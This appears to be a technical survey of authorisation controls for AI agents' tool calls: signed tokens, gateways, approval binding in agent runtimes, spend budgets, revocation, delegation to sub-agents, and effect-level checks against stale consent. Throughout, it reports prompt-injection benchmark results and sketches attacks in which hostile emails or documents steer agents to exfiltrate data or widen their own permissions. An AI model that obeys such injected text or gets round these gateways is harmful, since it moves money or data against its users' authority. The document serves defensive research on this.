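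### A separate authoriser, token and gateway

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built a system that separates the decision to grant authority from its enforcement and leaves neither to the model. A policy engine examines each tool call the agent proposes and, if the call passes, issues a signed token. A gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

A call must meet all seven of the policy engine's conditions. These include a permitted purpose for the tool, a trustworthy source for sensitive arguments, and any earlier steps the policy requires. In the example policy for a bank, an agent must get permission to check the balance before it can send money. The token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The token's signature proves only that nobody has altered it, so the gateway also checks the agent's identity, the action, the resource,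 the expiry time, the remaining calls, and whether anyone has revoked the token.

In AGENTCAP, developers write the policy in advance and no person approves individual requests. The experiments therefore test how well the enforcement works and don't measure how people decide. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used two standard collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054).

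| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AGENTCAP | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

Without any attack, AGENTCAP lowered task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Issuing and verifying a token each took less than a tenth of a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

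Some of the remaining attacks were meant to make the agent write a misleading answer, which no check on tool calls can stop. Others got through even though the gateway enforced the policy correctly, because the policy either didn't protect a particular argument or left a source of hostile text unlabelled.

A policy that is too strict can prevent an agent from completing legitimate tasks. In Progent, a model writes the policy while the agent works. Progent and AGENTCAP stopped about the same share of attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but Progent completed only 59.6% of user tasks under attack, compared with 74.9% for AGENTCAP. Progent's policies often limited arguments to values that the model had predicted from the task, which blocked legitimate calls with other values.

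These are good results, but the researchers wrote each policy by hand after reading the benchmark's tools and user tasks. They finalised the policies before the tests and included no rules about particular attacks. A real company would have to write policies for tasks it hadn't seen. The researchers also ran each condition only once, and no attacker adapted to the defence.

A separate scripted scenario shows why a grant needs more than an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A control with only those two limits let eight calls through before the allowance ran out. AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls in the same scenario.

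### Why approval can't supply missing authority

Suppose the shop lets Maria approve refunds of up to $200, and the agent asks her to approve one for $900. The software should block the refund even if she clicks "yes", because she can't give the agent authority that the shop hasn't given her. Someone with a limit of at least $900 would have to approve it.

Agent libOS builds this rule into the check it makes before every action. In simplified form:

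admit = live process ∧ capability ∧ within the task's ceiling ∧ (policy allows ∨ person approves) ∧ within budget ∧ recognised operation

The symbol ∨ means "or". A person's approval can make the part in brackets true but has no effect on the other parts. Zhang states that human approval can't make up for a missing capability. The runtime also repeats its checks just before it contacts the outside service, because someone may have changed the task's authority while the request was waiting.

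Zhang compared the full runtime with a wrapper that asks for confirmation and then runs the tool, using the same 33 scripted tasks for both. With the wrapper, 20 of the 64 effects that occurred were unauthorised, compared with none of 119 in the full runtime. Zhang made the wrapper deliberately simple, so the figures illustrate what goes wrong without the other checks rather than how commercial products perform. Removing the approval check from the full runtime also produced no unauthorised effects, apparently because the tasks contained little that only a person's refusal would have stopped. The tasks therefore can't show how much approval adds.

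Liu tested the same rule on MCP-style systems with 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. Liu's runtime, HCP, uses grants and handles. The gateway is a separate program that enforces the same rules without sharing HCP's code.

| Control | Attacks that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate workflows completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection only | 18 | 25 |
| Connection checks, with every prompt approved | 11 | 24 |
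| Connection checks, with every prompt declined | 3 | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Independent gateway | 0 | 25 |

Declining every prompt still let three attacks through, because some routes never raised one. It also stopped 11 legitimate workflows. Grants did better on both counts because they distinguish between calls, which a fixed answer to every prompt can't do.

Liu then removed checks from HCP one at a time. Six more attacks succeeded without the check that compares the call with the grant. Removing the approval check let no additional attacks succeed, although three trials gave no clear result. A separate test showed that, without approval, a granted write would run without anyone's consent. A system that requires approval for some actions therefore needs both checks.

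In further tests with live models, HCP and the gateway together refused 241 attempts to write or change something. When Liu replayed the recorded sessions with all 241 allowed, as if someone had approved everything, four attackers' goals succeeded. Most of the refused writes did not serve an attacker, and agents completed fewer tasks under the controls. In one set of sessions without attacks, they completed the user's task 68 times out of 69 with no control, 60 out of 68 with the gateway and 59 out of 67 with HCP. Liu had derived the grants from the benchmark's model solutions, so the controls could refuse an agent that solved a task another way.

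HCP and the gateway also sent a secret to a permitted address when the agent had read it and included it in a message as ordinary text. A basic grant controls which call the agent may make and to whom, so a secret inside a permitted message passes the check. Liu prevented this by giving the agent a handle to the secret instead of its text, but that didn't help if the agent already knew the secret from elsewhere.

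### Ten agent runtimes

Developers usually rely on an existing runtime to pause an agent for approval, so Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes in 2026. They wrote a test program for each one they could run, using a stand-in for the language model, and checked whether the runtime ensured that the call it executed after approval was the one the person had approved.

A runtime passed if someone who could resume the paused task or edit its saved data still couldn't change the approved call. It got a partial result if only someone who could edit the saved data could change the call, and it failed if access to the resume function was enough. This gap differs from the one in Mellafe Zuvic's audit, which looked for checks on the arguments of calls that nobody had to approve.

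| Runtime and version | Does the approval bind the call? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5, approval function | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, check before tool calls | Fail (low severity) |

Three of the eight passed, one partly passed and four failed. The other two runtimes were smolagents 1.26.0, which has no built-in approval, and OpenClaw 2026.10.3, whose code the researchers read but didn't run. They also left out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, which are proprietary. MCP's pass concerns only the call and doesn't mean the person sees enough to judge it. In the display tests, two very different payments could produce the same form.

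An earlier public report listed Agno versions up to 3.0.9 as affected. Kodathala and colleagues found the same problem in 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, so a team that upgraded to either version would still have it.

Single use, meaning that one approval permits only one call, could be tested in seven cases. Two passed because the runtime asks for approval again for every call. In the other five, a call could run twice on one approval if someone restored the task to an earlier saved state. None of the runtimes produces a signed record that an outsider could verify.

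Each result applies to one version and to its approval feature as documented. A team can close several of these gaps by giving each approval its own nonce and expiry time, and by letting only a trusted service resume a paused task. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, attacks that replaced the arguments or reused the approval succeeded every time when an approval covered only the session, but never against Agent Step-Up, which binds approvals properly.

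### What enforcement depends on

This protects the shop only if every refund has to pass through the enforcement point, which can be hard to arrange. Agent libOS, for example, offers limited operations for Git, the program that tracks changes to code, and can block secret files from going to a remote server. But if the agent also has permission to run other programs, one of them can start Git with all of the user's authority. Zhang recommends stronger isolation where that risk is unacceptable.

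The agent also mustn't have the payment service's key, or it could skip the gateway and call the service directly. *SUDP* (2026) gives such keys to a component called a custodian, which uses a key only for the specific operation the user signed. The payment service needs no changes because it receives the same kind of credential as before.

Canonicalisation has to match what the tool will actually do. When Liu made HCP trust the caller's description of a resource instead of looking it up, still no attacks in the main test succeeded, but a test designed for that check exposed a file that the caller had no permission to read. Too much normalisation can also cause mistakes. Agent Step-Up ignores case in email addresses, which is almost always right, but Liu found that ignoring case in fields that identify people can let a call reach a different recipient.

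Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that Agent Step-Up executes only what the user approved. The proof requires that the user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, that only the real user can register a phone, and that the approval page shows the same action that the phone signs. When the researchers removed any one of these conditions, Tamarin found an attack. The proof also assumes that the gateway's code and the services behind it work correctly. If the payment service sends $80 to the wrong card, or a colleague refunds the order between the check and the payment, the grant will still have covered the call.

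## Limits, expiry, revocation and delegation

A grant for one exact refund needs only a record of whether the agent has used it. When a grant covers several calls, the enforcement point also has to know how much money the agent has paid out, which calls are still waiting for an answer and whether anyone has withdrawn the grant. These facts change after Maria approves the grant, so they have to be kept outside its text, in a store that the enforcement point reads and updates at every call.

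### A lost reply and a $120 budget

If Maria's request is approved in its original form, the agent can refund a total of $120 in two uses across orders 4417 and 4418. The agent sends the $80 refund for order 4417. The payment service pays the customer, but its reply never reaches the shop, so the agent treats the call as failed and sends it again. If the enforcement point subtracts money only when it receives confirmation that a refund succeeded, its record still shows $120 and it allows the second $80 refund. The customer now has $160 from a $120 budget. The limit on uses doesn't prevent this, because the retry counts as the second use.

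The remedy is to set the money aside before sending anything. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, specifies how to do this. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and not a standard. It puts the fixed terms of a grant in a signed receipt and the running totals in a shared database, which calculates:

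remaining = total − consumed − reserved

Each refund then goes through three steps:

1. **Reserve.** In one indivisible step, the database checks that the grant is still valid, that this operation's identifier is new and that enough money remains. It adds the amount to "reserved" and sets a deadline for sending the call.
2. **Execute.** Just before the call leaves, the database checks the deadline and the grant again and moves the amount from "reserved" to "consumed". Only then does the software contact the payment service.
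3. **Commit.** The software records the outcome as executed or, if it can't tell, as indeterminate. The totals don't change, because the money already counts as consumed.

With these steps, the lost reply no longer matters to the budget:

| Event | Reserved | Consumed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria approves the grant | $0 | $0 | $120 |
| The software reserves $80 for order 4417 | $80 | $0 | $40 |
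| The refund leaves for the payment service | $0 | $80 | $40 |
| No reply arrives, so the outcome is indeterminate | $0 | $80 | $40 |
| The agent tries $80 again, and the database refuses | $0 | $80 | $40 |
| The agent refunds $40 on order 4418 | $0 | $120 | $0 |

If the software crashes after reserving the $80 but before sending the call, the database has no record that the call was sent. Once the deadline has passed, the database can safely return the $80 to the budget. It keeps the operation's identifier, so nobody can reuse it.

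The budget stopped the retry here only because $80 was more than the remaining $40. If the agent had started with the $40 refund and lost that reply, a second $40 refund would have fit within the budget. The identifier is meant to prevent such duplicates. Schrock requires the database to reject any identifier already used under the same grant, and requires the caller to ask about the original operation instead of retrying under a new identifier. But Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout an agent may make a new plan, change the arguments, split the request or switch tools, and the new attempt no longer shares the old identifier. Separate single-use entries for the two orders would help here too, since the database would reject a second refund on order 4418 under any identifier.

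Wei and Xiong prove that reservations keep spending within a budget *B* even when several agents work at once. The proof rests on one inequality:

reserved + consumed ≤ *B*

The inequality holds at the start, when "reserved" and "consumed" are both zero. The database accepts a reservation only if the inequality will still hold afterwards, and moving money from "reserved" to "consumed" leaves their sum unchanged. The inequality therefore always holds, whatever the order or timing of the calls.

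The proof holds only with a single authoritative database. If the shop ran two independent copies, each could approve $120. The proof also covers only one task. Someone who splits a large job into ten tasks, each with its own $120 grant, can spend $1,200. Wei and Xiong therefore add a second budget for the principal that carries over from task to task.

Schrock's company has written a reference implementation and tests for overspending, repeated identifiers and simultaneous requests. Nobody has built an independent version or used this one for production payments. The draft requires a second revocation check just before sending money, but the code checks only when it reserves the money.

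### Resolving an unknown outcome

Counting a refund as spent when its outcome is unknown protects the shop's money, but the customer may get nothing, because the payment service might never have received the call. Under Schrock's rules, once the call has been sent, the $80 doesn't go back into the budget just because nobody can find out what happened, so Maria would have to approve a new refund.

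*AID-Guard* describes a way to replace a failed payment attempt without a new approval. While the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place and the system issues no replacement. The system first checks with the provider whether the payment went through, and records it if it did. If it didn't, the provider must permanently block the original request, because it could still be in a queue and go through later. The paper calls this block a delivery fence. Only then can the system either release the money or allow one replacement, which takes over the same reservation.

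For this to work, the provider must support a stable identifier for each request and cancellation that also rejects requests arriving late. It must also report the final outcome reliably and keep a record of it for as long as recovery might take. Without these, *AID-Guard* keeps the money reserved and allows no retry.

The researchers tested the cancellation step on Stripe's test system. In 30 trials they cancelled a payment, and each time Stripe rejected a later attempt to confirm the original and accepted one replacement. They then sent "confirm" and "cancel" at the same moment for 30 new payments. The cancellation took effect first every time, so this test did not show what happens when the confirmation does, although separate trials covered ordinary successful payments. In ten more trials the software crashed after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before recording the cancellation,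 and on restart it waited for Stripe's response before allowing a replacement. Ten trials with scheduled emails at Resend, an email service, also produced no duplicates. Resend stores request identifiers for only 24 hours, so its protection against duplicates lasts no longer than that.

The trials moved no real money and can't cover every network failure. The prototype was also slow, taking a median of 6.8 seconds for a normal protected action, compared with 2.9 seconds without protection. Recovering from a confirmed failure took 14.5 seconds on average. A shop could accept that delay for a refund, but it would be a nuisance for an agent that edits hundreds of files.

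### Four ways to end a grant

| What ends the grant | What the software needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A clock time | A trusted clock | The time may be too long for a quick task or too short for a slow one |
| A number of uses | A shared counter | Unused calls stay available |
| The end of a subtask | A trusted signal that the work is finished | An early signal blocks legitimate follow-up work |
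| Revocation | A person or program that withdraws the grant, and a status check at each call | It comes too late for a call that has already left |

A grant can combine a time limit with a use limit. Maria's lasts an hour and allows two uses. If the agent makes both refunds in the first three minutes, the grant ends. If it makes only one in that time, the other refund stays available for 57 more minutes, even if the agent has moved on to reading complaint emails.

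An agent can't start a new refund under an expired grant, but the software must still be able to record the result of one sent before the grant expired. Otherwise, a refund sent a second before expiry might never get a final entry in the accounts.

The effect of revocation also depends on timing. Suppose Maria learns that the customer for order 4417 wants a new lamp and withdraws the grant. If the agent hasn't reserved the $80, the database rejects the reservation. If it has reserved the money but not sent the call, Schrock's second check stops the refund and releases the $80. If it has sent the call, only the payment service can still cancel the refund. Similarly, Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing access to a document prevents further reading but doesn't remove what the agent has already copied or recall an email it has sent.

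Schrock also describes an optional emergency freeze, which stops new operations for a whole group of grants. Lifting the freeze doesn't restore reservations made before it, so an agent has to reserve the money again.

### Ending access with the subtask

People usually want access to last as long as the work that needs it, and time limits and use counts only approximate this. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents designed to tie access directly to the duration of the work. The title refers to temporary access that remains usable after the reason for it has gone.

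In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a project. It starts with access to `src/api.py`, the tests for that file and the program that runs them. It will probably also need `src/serialization.py`, but only for part of the job. A task contract, which exists before the agent starts, lists that file as available on request and a note about packaging as forbidden. Access to the extra file then goes through a cycle:

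1. **Request.** The agent asks for the file. PORTICO compares the request with the contract and the current phase of work. The agent's explanation carries no weight.
2. **Grant.** If a rule in the contract matches, PORTICO creates handles for the file, which appear among the agent's options at the next step. Nothing has read or changed the file yet.
3. **Invoke.** The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file, and PORTICO checks them each time.

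The grant closes when PORTICO receives a trusted event. This can be a passing result from tests that the monitor itself started, a message from the workflow software that the subtask or phase is over, or an authenticated revocation. If the model merely writes "subgoal complete", PORTICO logs the text but does not close the grant. Otherwise, a hostile file could cause the agent to keep a grant open or to close one it still needed.

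PORTICO processes these events before it evaluates the agent's next call. It removes the handles from the agent's options and refuses any attempt to use an old one. The agent may still remember the file's name and contents, but it can't open the file again. Renewing access takes a new trusted event, such as a new phase of work or a person's approval, so repeating the request isn't enough.

To isolate the effect of revoking grants, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that started with the same access and issued the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. Both completed the task in all 10 runs. When the agent then tried to read a file after its subtask had ended, PORTICO refused in all 10 runs and the other system allowed it in all 10. In six separate scripted cases that attempted a forbidden write through an old handle, PORTICO allowed none and the system without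 revocation allowed all six. The results were the same in six further cases that used a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, and covered file changes, changes to Git data and network access.

These tests are very small, and their results follow almost directly from the designs. For example, a system that never revokes anything can be expected to accept an old handle. The repeated runs used the same tasks with the model's randomness turned down, so Santos-Grueiro treats them as reproducibility checks, not independent samples. The tests show that the closing rule works as intended across several kinds of action, but not how often an agent would misuse leftover access in ordinary work.

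PORTICO's tests give some idea of how often revocation stops agents from finishing tasks. In a supplementary set of 42 combinations of real-project tasks and models, agents completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 without revocation. Some grants closed too early, some contracts provided no way to reopen access, and some agents didn't ask for it to be reopened. In the main test on real projects, agents completed all 14 tasks under every control and did nothing forbidden even with full access. That test therefore shows that PORTICO can work with real code, but not that it improves safety.

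Refusing expired options seems more important than hiding them from the agent. A version that kept a broad list of options in view, but made the same checks before each action, also blocked every old handle. With the broad list, agents made more forbidden attempts in one set of tests (84 versus 67) and fewer in another (39 versus 48).

### Passing authority to sub-agents

Maria's agent might hand order 4418 to a sub-agent while it works on order 4417 itself. If the agent passed on its whole grant, a hostile email that reached the sub-agent could affect both refunds. It should pass on less, for example one refund of up to $40 on order 4418 within the next 20 minutes. This is called attenuation, and it is the only form of delegation in AGAC, Wei and Xiong's model. The new grant must be equal to or narrower than the old one, so it can't add effects or drop restrictions.

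Wei and Xiong prove that this rule holds along a chain of any length. Call Maria's grant γ₀ and the grant after *k* handovers γₖ, and write γ′ ≤ γ when γ′ is equal to or narrower than γ. The proof is by induction:

- Maria's own grant is no wider than itself, so γ₀ ≤ γ₀.
- Suppose that γₖ ≤ γ₀. The rule for the next handover gives γₖ₊₁ ≤ γₖ. Anything the newest grant permits, γₖ also permits, and therefore so does γ₀. Every restriction in γ₀ is still in γₖ, and therefore in γₖ₊₁. So γₖ₊₁ ≤ γ₀.

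Since the enforcement point compares each call with the caller's grant, no sub-agent in the chain can cause an effect outside Maria's grant, even if an attacker controls it completely. The proof depends on the enforcement point verifying every handover and receiving the actual limits, and these conditions are hard to meet. If an intermediate service turns "one refund of up to $40 on order 4418" into "may issue refunds", the shop loses this protection.

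The proof also doesn't cover totals. Maria's agent could give two sub-agents a $120 grant each. Neither grant is wider than the original, but together they allow $240. Zhou and Zhang give a similar example in which a user wants one item, the agent lets two helpers buy one each, and the user ends up with two.

One solution is for all the agents to reserve money from the same budget, as in Wei and Xiong's model. Schrock instead funds each child grant from its parent. To create a $40 grant for the sub-agent, the database deducts $40 from the parent grant, which leaves $80. The sub-agent can then never spend the main agent's share. But dividing the money in advance can leave one agent short while another has money left, and revoking the sub-agent's grant doesn't return the $40 to the parent. A shared budget is more flexible, though one faulty sub-agent could spend it all.

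The usual technique for narrowing a credential is the one used in macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. A macaroon is a credential to which a holder can add restrictions, called caveats. Adding a caveat replaces the macaroon's signature with a new one, calculated from the caveat and the previous signature. A holder can therefore add "only order 4418" without contacting the issuer, but someone who receives the narrower macaroon can't remove that caveat, because they don't have the earlier signature. The service that issued the original can check the whole chain by repeating the calculation. As with other signed tokens, a server still has to keep track of the money spent.

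### Purpose, destination and cancelled work

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies attenuation to agents that handle confidential data. Each grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the permitted kinds of data, operations and destinations, and the number of further handovers allowed. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent gives the formatting to a worker. The worker's grant covers only the purpose "contract summary, formatting" and permits only the user as a destination. The contract contains a malicious instruction to send its restrictive terms to an outside web address. The monitor blocks this because the address isn't in the worker's grant, and the worker can't pass on a destination it doesn't have.

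Revoking a grant also disables every grant that descends from it. This matters because agent systems often queue work, so a worker may start after the user has cancelled the task. Schrock makes this optional. In "cascade" mode, revoking a parent disables all its descendants, while in "direct" mode, grants already issued under it remain valid. Cascade mode suits Maria, who would expect cancelling the refunds to cancel all of them. Direct mode might suit a company that has already given a contractor's agent a budget for work in progress.

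Tran-Truong and colleagues tested 45 violations across five office workflows. In each, the agent tried to send data to a forbidden destination, give a worker more authority than its own, or act after revocation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed 45 matching legitimate actions. The researchers acknowledge that any correct implementation of the rules would do the same. A comparison with a fixed list of permitted destinations is more useful. The list allowed ten actions that DelegateGuard blocked. In five of them the user had already cancelled the task, and in the other five the worker tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

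In longer conversations with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without protection (84.4%) and in 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard (20%). Agents completed all the legitimate tasks. All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the worker had permission to post a comment that outsiders could read. The monitor checked only that permission, not the comment's content. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor that ignores content can prevent this kind of leak. It can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a secret, so it must allow both or block both.

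They also tested a first grant that was too wide. With one outside web address added "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor still followed its rules correctly and stopped the 15 attacks that used revoked grants. But attenuation only guarantees that later grants are no wider than the first, so it gives little protection if the first already permits the harmful action.

### How wide a reusable grant should be

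If the first grant is as narrow as possible, the agent has to keep asking for more. *AID-Guard* tested this trade-off by comparing three forms of grant on 48 harmless tasks. The first permitted one exact call, the second one call that fitted a typed template, and the third permitted three calls that fitted the template.

| Form of grant | Tasks completed with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Tasks completed with Qwen3 Max |
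|---|---|---|
| One exact call | 12 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| One call that fits a template | 14 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Three calls that fit a template | 22 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

Reuse seems to have helped more than looser matching, though the runs varied too much to measure the effect precisely. Even the widest form fell well short of the 41 and 42 tasks that the same models completed without protection in an earlier run. In that earlier run, most of the additional failures under exact grants happened because the agent called an expected tool with arguments other than the approved ones, as would happen if it worded an email slightly differently from the plan.

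None of the 864 attacks against the three forms succeeded. This is little evidence of how dangerous the wider forms are, because only 8 of 288 attacks succeeded without any protection in the earlier run.

A wide grant can permit actions that the approver never considered. If Maria approves "refunds up to $100 on any order this month" to avoid more prompts, she also approves refunds to customers she doesn't know, on orders that don't exist yet. Attackers can encourage such grants. In *From Approval to Abuse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the reusable command rules coding agents proposed under the influence of hostile content covered 56.9% of the capability tests in their category. If Maria doesn't want to decide in advance for a whole month, she will probably choose "ask", as most participants did in Yan's experiment, and the prompts will return.

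Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorisation as a solution. The agent first gets limited access to explore, uses what it learns to find a plan that fits its existing grant, and asks for more only if no adequate plan fits. Maria could let the agent search orders and read complaints all week, since these actions don't move money. Once the agent has found orders 4417 and 4418, it can ask for exactly those refunds. She doesn't have to predict the order numbers, and the refund grant can be narrow because the agent already knows what it needs. Zhou and Zhang also suggest that one approval should cover several calls that carry out the same decision, for as long as the approval's conditions hold.

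They haven't tested this proposal, but PORTICO's results offer some support. On a set of 37 coding tasks, agents that could use only their initial access succeeded in 21% of runs. When agents could request the additional files listed in the contract, they succeeded in 87% and still did nothing forbidden. Agents with full access succeeded in 97%. But PORTICO granted these requests automatically. If a person had to answer each one, the number of prompts would matter too.

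The early stages still carry risk. An agent with access to complaints for a week can read every hostile email that arrives in that time, and one of them may influence the refund it proposes. If the agent can send messages, it can also disclose private information it has read. The exploratory grant therefore needs its own limits on which records the agent may read and where it may send them.

Wei and Xiong would set the breadth of a grant by whether someone can undo its effect. Standing permission could cover reading and reversible changes, such as editing a draft. Payments, disclosures and physical actions would need a grant with fresh human approval, and no single person should control the whole process. One approval could still cover several payments. Maria could approve a list of 20 refunds each afternoon, with an order number, an amount and a single use for each. She would have to read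 20 lines carefully, but she would see every refund she was authorising.

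## Authorising the effect where it happens

Suppose the shop's refund tool has no field for a card. The agent gives an order number, an amount and the value `original_payment_method`. When the refund runs, the payment service looks up the card saved on the customer's account. When Maria approves an $80 refund on order 4417, the saved card ends in 0312. Half an hour later, a thief who has broken into the customer's account replaces that card with one ending in 6120. The agent then makes the approved call, and the $80 goes to the thief.

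Checks on the call can't catch this. The arguments are exactly the ones Maria approved, so the digest still matches, and the right session holds an unused, unexpired grant. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this failure stale consent. The call stays the same, but something it depends on changes after the approval, so it has a different effect from the one the person approved. Besides pointers such as "original payment method", the paper lists several other causes:

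- **An alias gains members.** A message to the shop's supplier list goes to everyone on the list when the agent sends it, including people who joined after the approval.
- **A query matches new rows.** "Delete draft orders older than 30 days" covers more orders tomorrow than it does today.
- **A default changes.** If the agent leaves out an optional `notify` argument and the payment service changes its default to "yes", the refund also emails the customer.

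Stale approvals have affected real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* examined 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval still applied after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting a script that a person had approved running. In the other 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the prompt hadn't shown. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the counts are a poor guide to how common either failure is in other products.

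### Checking the effect instead of the call

Effect-local authorisation would handle Maria's refund in five steps:

1. **Resolve the action.** Trusted software looks up every pointer, alias and default, or asks the payment service for a dry run, which calculates the result without carrying it out.
2. **State the concrete effect.** Here it is "$80 to the card ending 0312", not "$80 to the original payment method".
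3. **Compare it with what someone has authorised.** If no existing authority covers the effect, the software asks Maria and saves the effect she approves.
4. **Recheck just before commit.** The software resolves the action again, immediately before the money moves.
5. **Refuse or ask again if the effect is broader.** The card now ends in 6120, so the refund stops and Maria sees a new request.

The facts in the first two steps must come from the service's records, not from the agent. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the program that hosts the agent takes a snapshot of those records before deciding on a call. Each snapshot has a revision number, and a user's confirmation is valid once, for one exact proposal at one revision. A planted note that the customer has already approved therefore has no effect on the decision.

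UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the last two steps with a program that publishes a makeup quiz to one student. The instructor approves the quiz, the student, the times and two preconditions: nobody has attempted the quiz and it isn't public yet. Just before publishing, the program checks the preconditions again and compares the current recipients with the approved ones. If anything differs, it stops and returns the reason, the state it found and a new proposal for the instructor to consider.

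*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* tested a similar procedure, called EffectGuard, which refuses only if the new effect goes beyond the approved one. The experiment covered four domains in which the state could change and four tool interface designs. Language models made 1,377 valid tool-call proposals. Approval of the tool, the session or the arguments let an unsafe, broader effect through in 7.8% of them, while EffectGuard let none through. Approving the exact arguments was no safer than approving the tool, presumably because the arguments hadn't changed.

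These were controlled domains, so we can't infer from the 7.8% how often approvals go stale in ordinary use. The comparison with two simpler remedies is more useful. Like EffectGuard, snapshot locking, which ties an approval to the state when it was given, stopped every unsafe effect, but it also blocked harmless actions, which EffectGuard did not. With snapshot locking in Maria's shop, a colleague could void her approval just by adding a note to the order.

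The other remedy is to replace each pointer or alias with its current value before asking for approval, for example by listing the suppliers' addresses. This worked well where possible, but it was possible in only 49.0% of cases, and it still let unsafe effects through when a pointer or default changed. Maria's shop couldn't use this remedy because her refund tool has no field for a card.

Interfaces that accepted such pointers created substantially more opportunities for stale consent than ones that took concrete values. A payment service could therefore avoid much of the problem by letting the caller specify the card.

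### At the gateway or inside the service

Rechecking at the shop's gateway leaves a short gap. After the gateway looks up the card, finds 0312 and sends the call, the thief could still change the card before the payment service acts on the call. A faster gateway shortens the gap, but only the payment service can check the card and pay the refund in one indivisible step.

Many web services already support part of this check through the HTTP header `If-Match`, which lets a caller make a change only if the record is still at a given version. *AID-Guard* requires the provider to enforce such a version check, or a lock, at commit whenever the authority for an action depends on something that can change. If replacing the saved card gives the customer's record a new version, the payment service would refuse the refund.

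A version check doesn't help when the approval changes and the record doesn't. If Maria withdraws her approval, the customer's record stays at the same version and the refund goes through. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* tested this with two separate services, one that held the approvals and one that held the records, which were support tickets. Each combination below had the same outcome in all 15 runs.

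| What happened | `If-Match` at the record service | Client checks both services, then sends the call | Record service uses up a single-use permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approval withdrawn before the check | **Wrongly allowed** | Refused | Refused |
| Approval withdrawn after the check | **Wrongly allowed** | **Wrongly allowed** | Refused |
| Approval replaced by another valid one | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

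In the last column, the approval service issues a short-lived permit for one exact effect on one version of the record. The record service checks the permit and uses it up in the same step as the change. If Maria withdraws her approval after the permit is issued, the permit can still be used until it expires. The table doesn't show this case, because every withdrawal in the runs came before the permit was issued.

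Checking the approval, issuing the permit and making the change took only about 50 milliseconds in total. Tying approvals to a whole record caused more trouble than this delay. In a related test, the service refused some legitimate updates just because a field the agent had never read had changed. When 16 workers tried to change one record at the same moment, only one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 permits obsolete. Such conflicts would rarely affect refunds on separate orders, but they could be a serious nuisance for agents that share a spreadsheet.

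The gateway still matters for disclosures. If an agent sends a customer's medical details to an outside service, the service has them as soon as the request arrives, even if it then refuses to act. Even a dry run can disclose data. The gateway therefore has to check the data leaving the shop, and the payment service has to check changes to its own records.

Many services aren't ready to check a caller's authority because they can't identify the caller. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools without any authentication.

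### Why one approval has to supply every fact

A service can check at the right moment and still make a mistake if it checks each fact separately. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* gives an example with a support ticket, which works the same way for a refund:

1. Maria approves the refund when the customer's record is at version 7 and the saved card ends in 0312.
2. The saved card changes to 6120, and the record moves to version 8.
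3. Maria approves a new request for version 8, becomes suspicious and withdraws that approval. She forgets the old one, which is still live.

The service looks for a live approval of a refund on order 4417 and finds the old one. It then looks for an approval that refers to the current version of the record and finds the new one. Both checks pass, so it pays the card ending 6120, although Maria has withdrawn the only approval that covered that card.

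Commit-time authorisation, the rule that the paper proposes, requires one complete justification for the exact effect. The justification always needs a live approval and a match between the request and the approved effect. Depending on the policy, it may also need current facts (such as the record's version), completed earlier steps and a path that nobody has cancelled. Under the paper's coherence condition, every piece of evidence must name the same justification. The difference from separate checks lies in the order of two logical symbols, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"):

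separate checks: ∀ fact *f*, ∃ justification *j* that supplies *f*

commit-time authorisation: ∃ justification *j* such that, ∀ fact *f*, *j* supplies *f*

Anything that passes the second test also passes the first, but Maria's two approvals pass only the first. The rule doesn't require every approval to stay valid, so if a colleague with the right authority has also approved the refund to the current card, that approval is enough.

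The paper includes a computer-checked proof that, under this rule, every accepted effect has a live approval given at the record's current version. The proof assumes that the services issue honest evidence with unique identifiers and that the policy requires a version. It does not rule out the theft if the saved card was left out of the facts to check.

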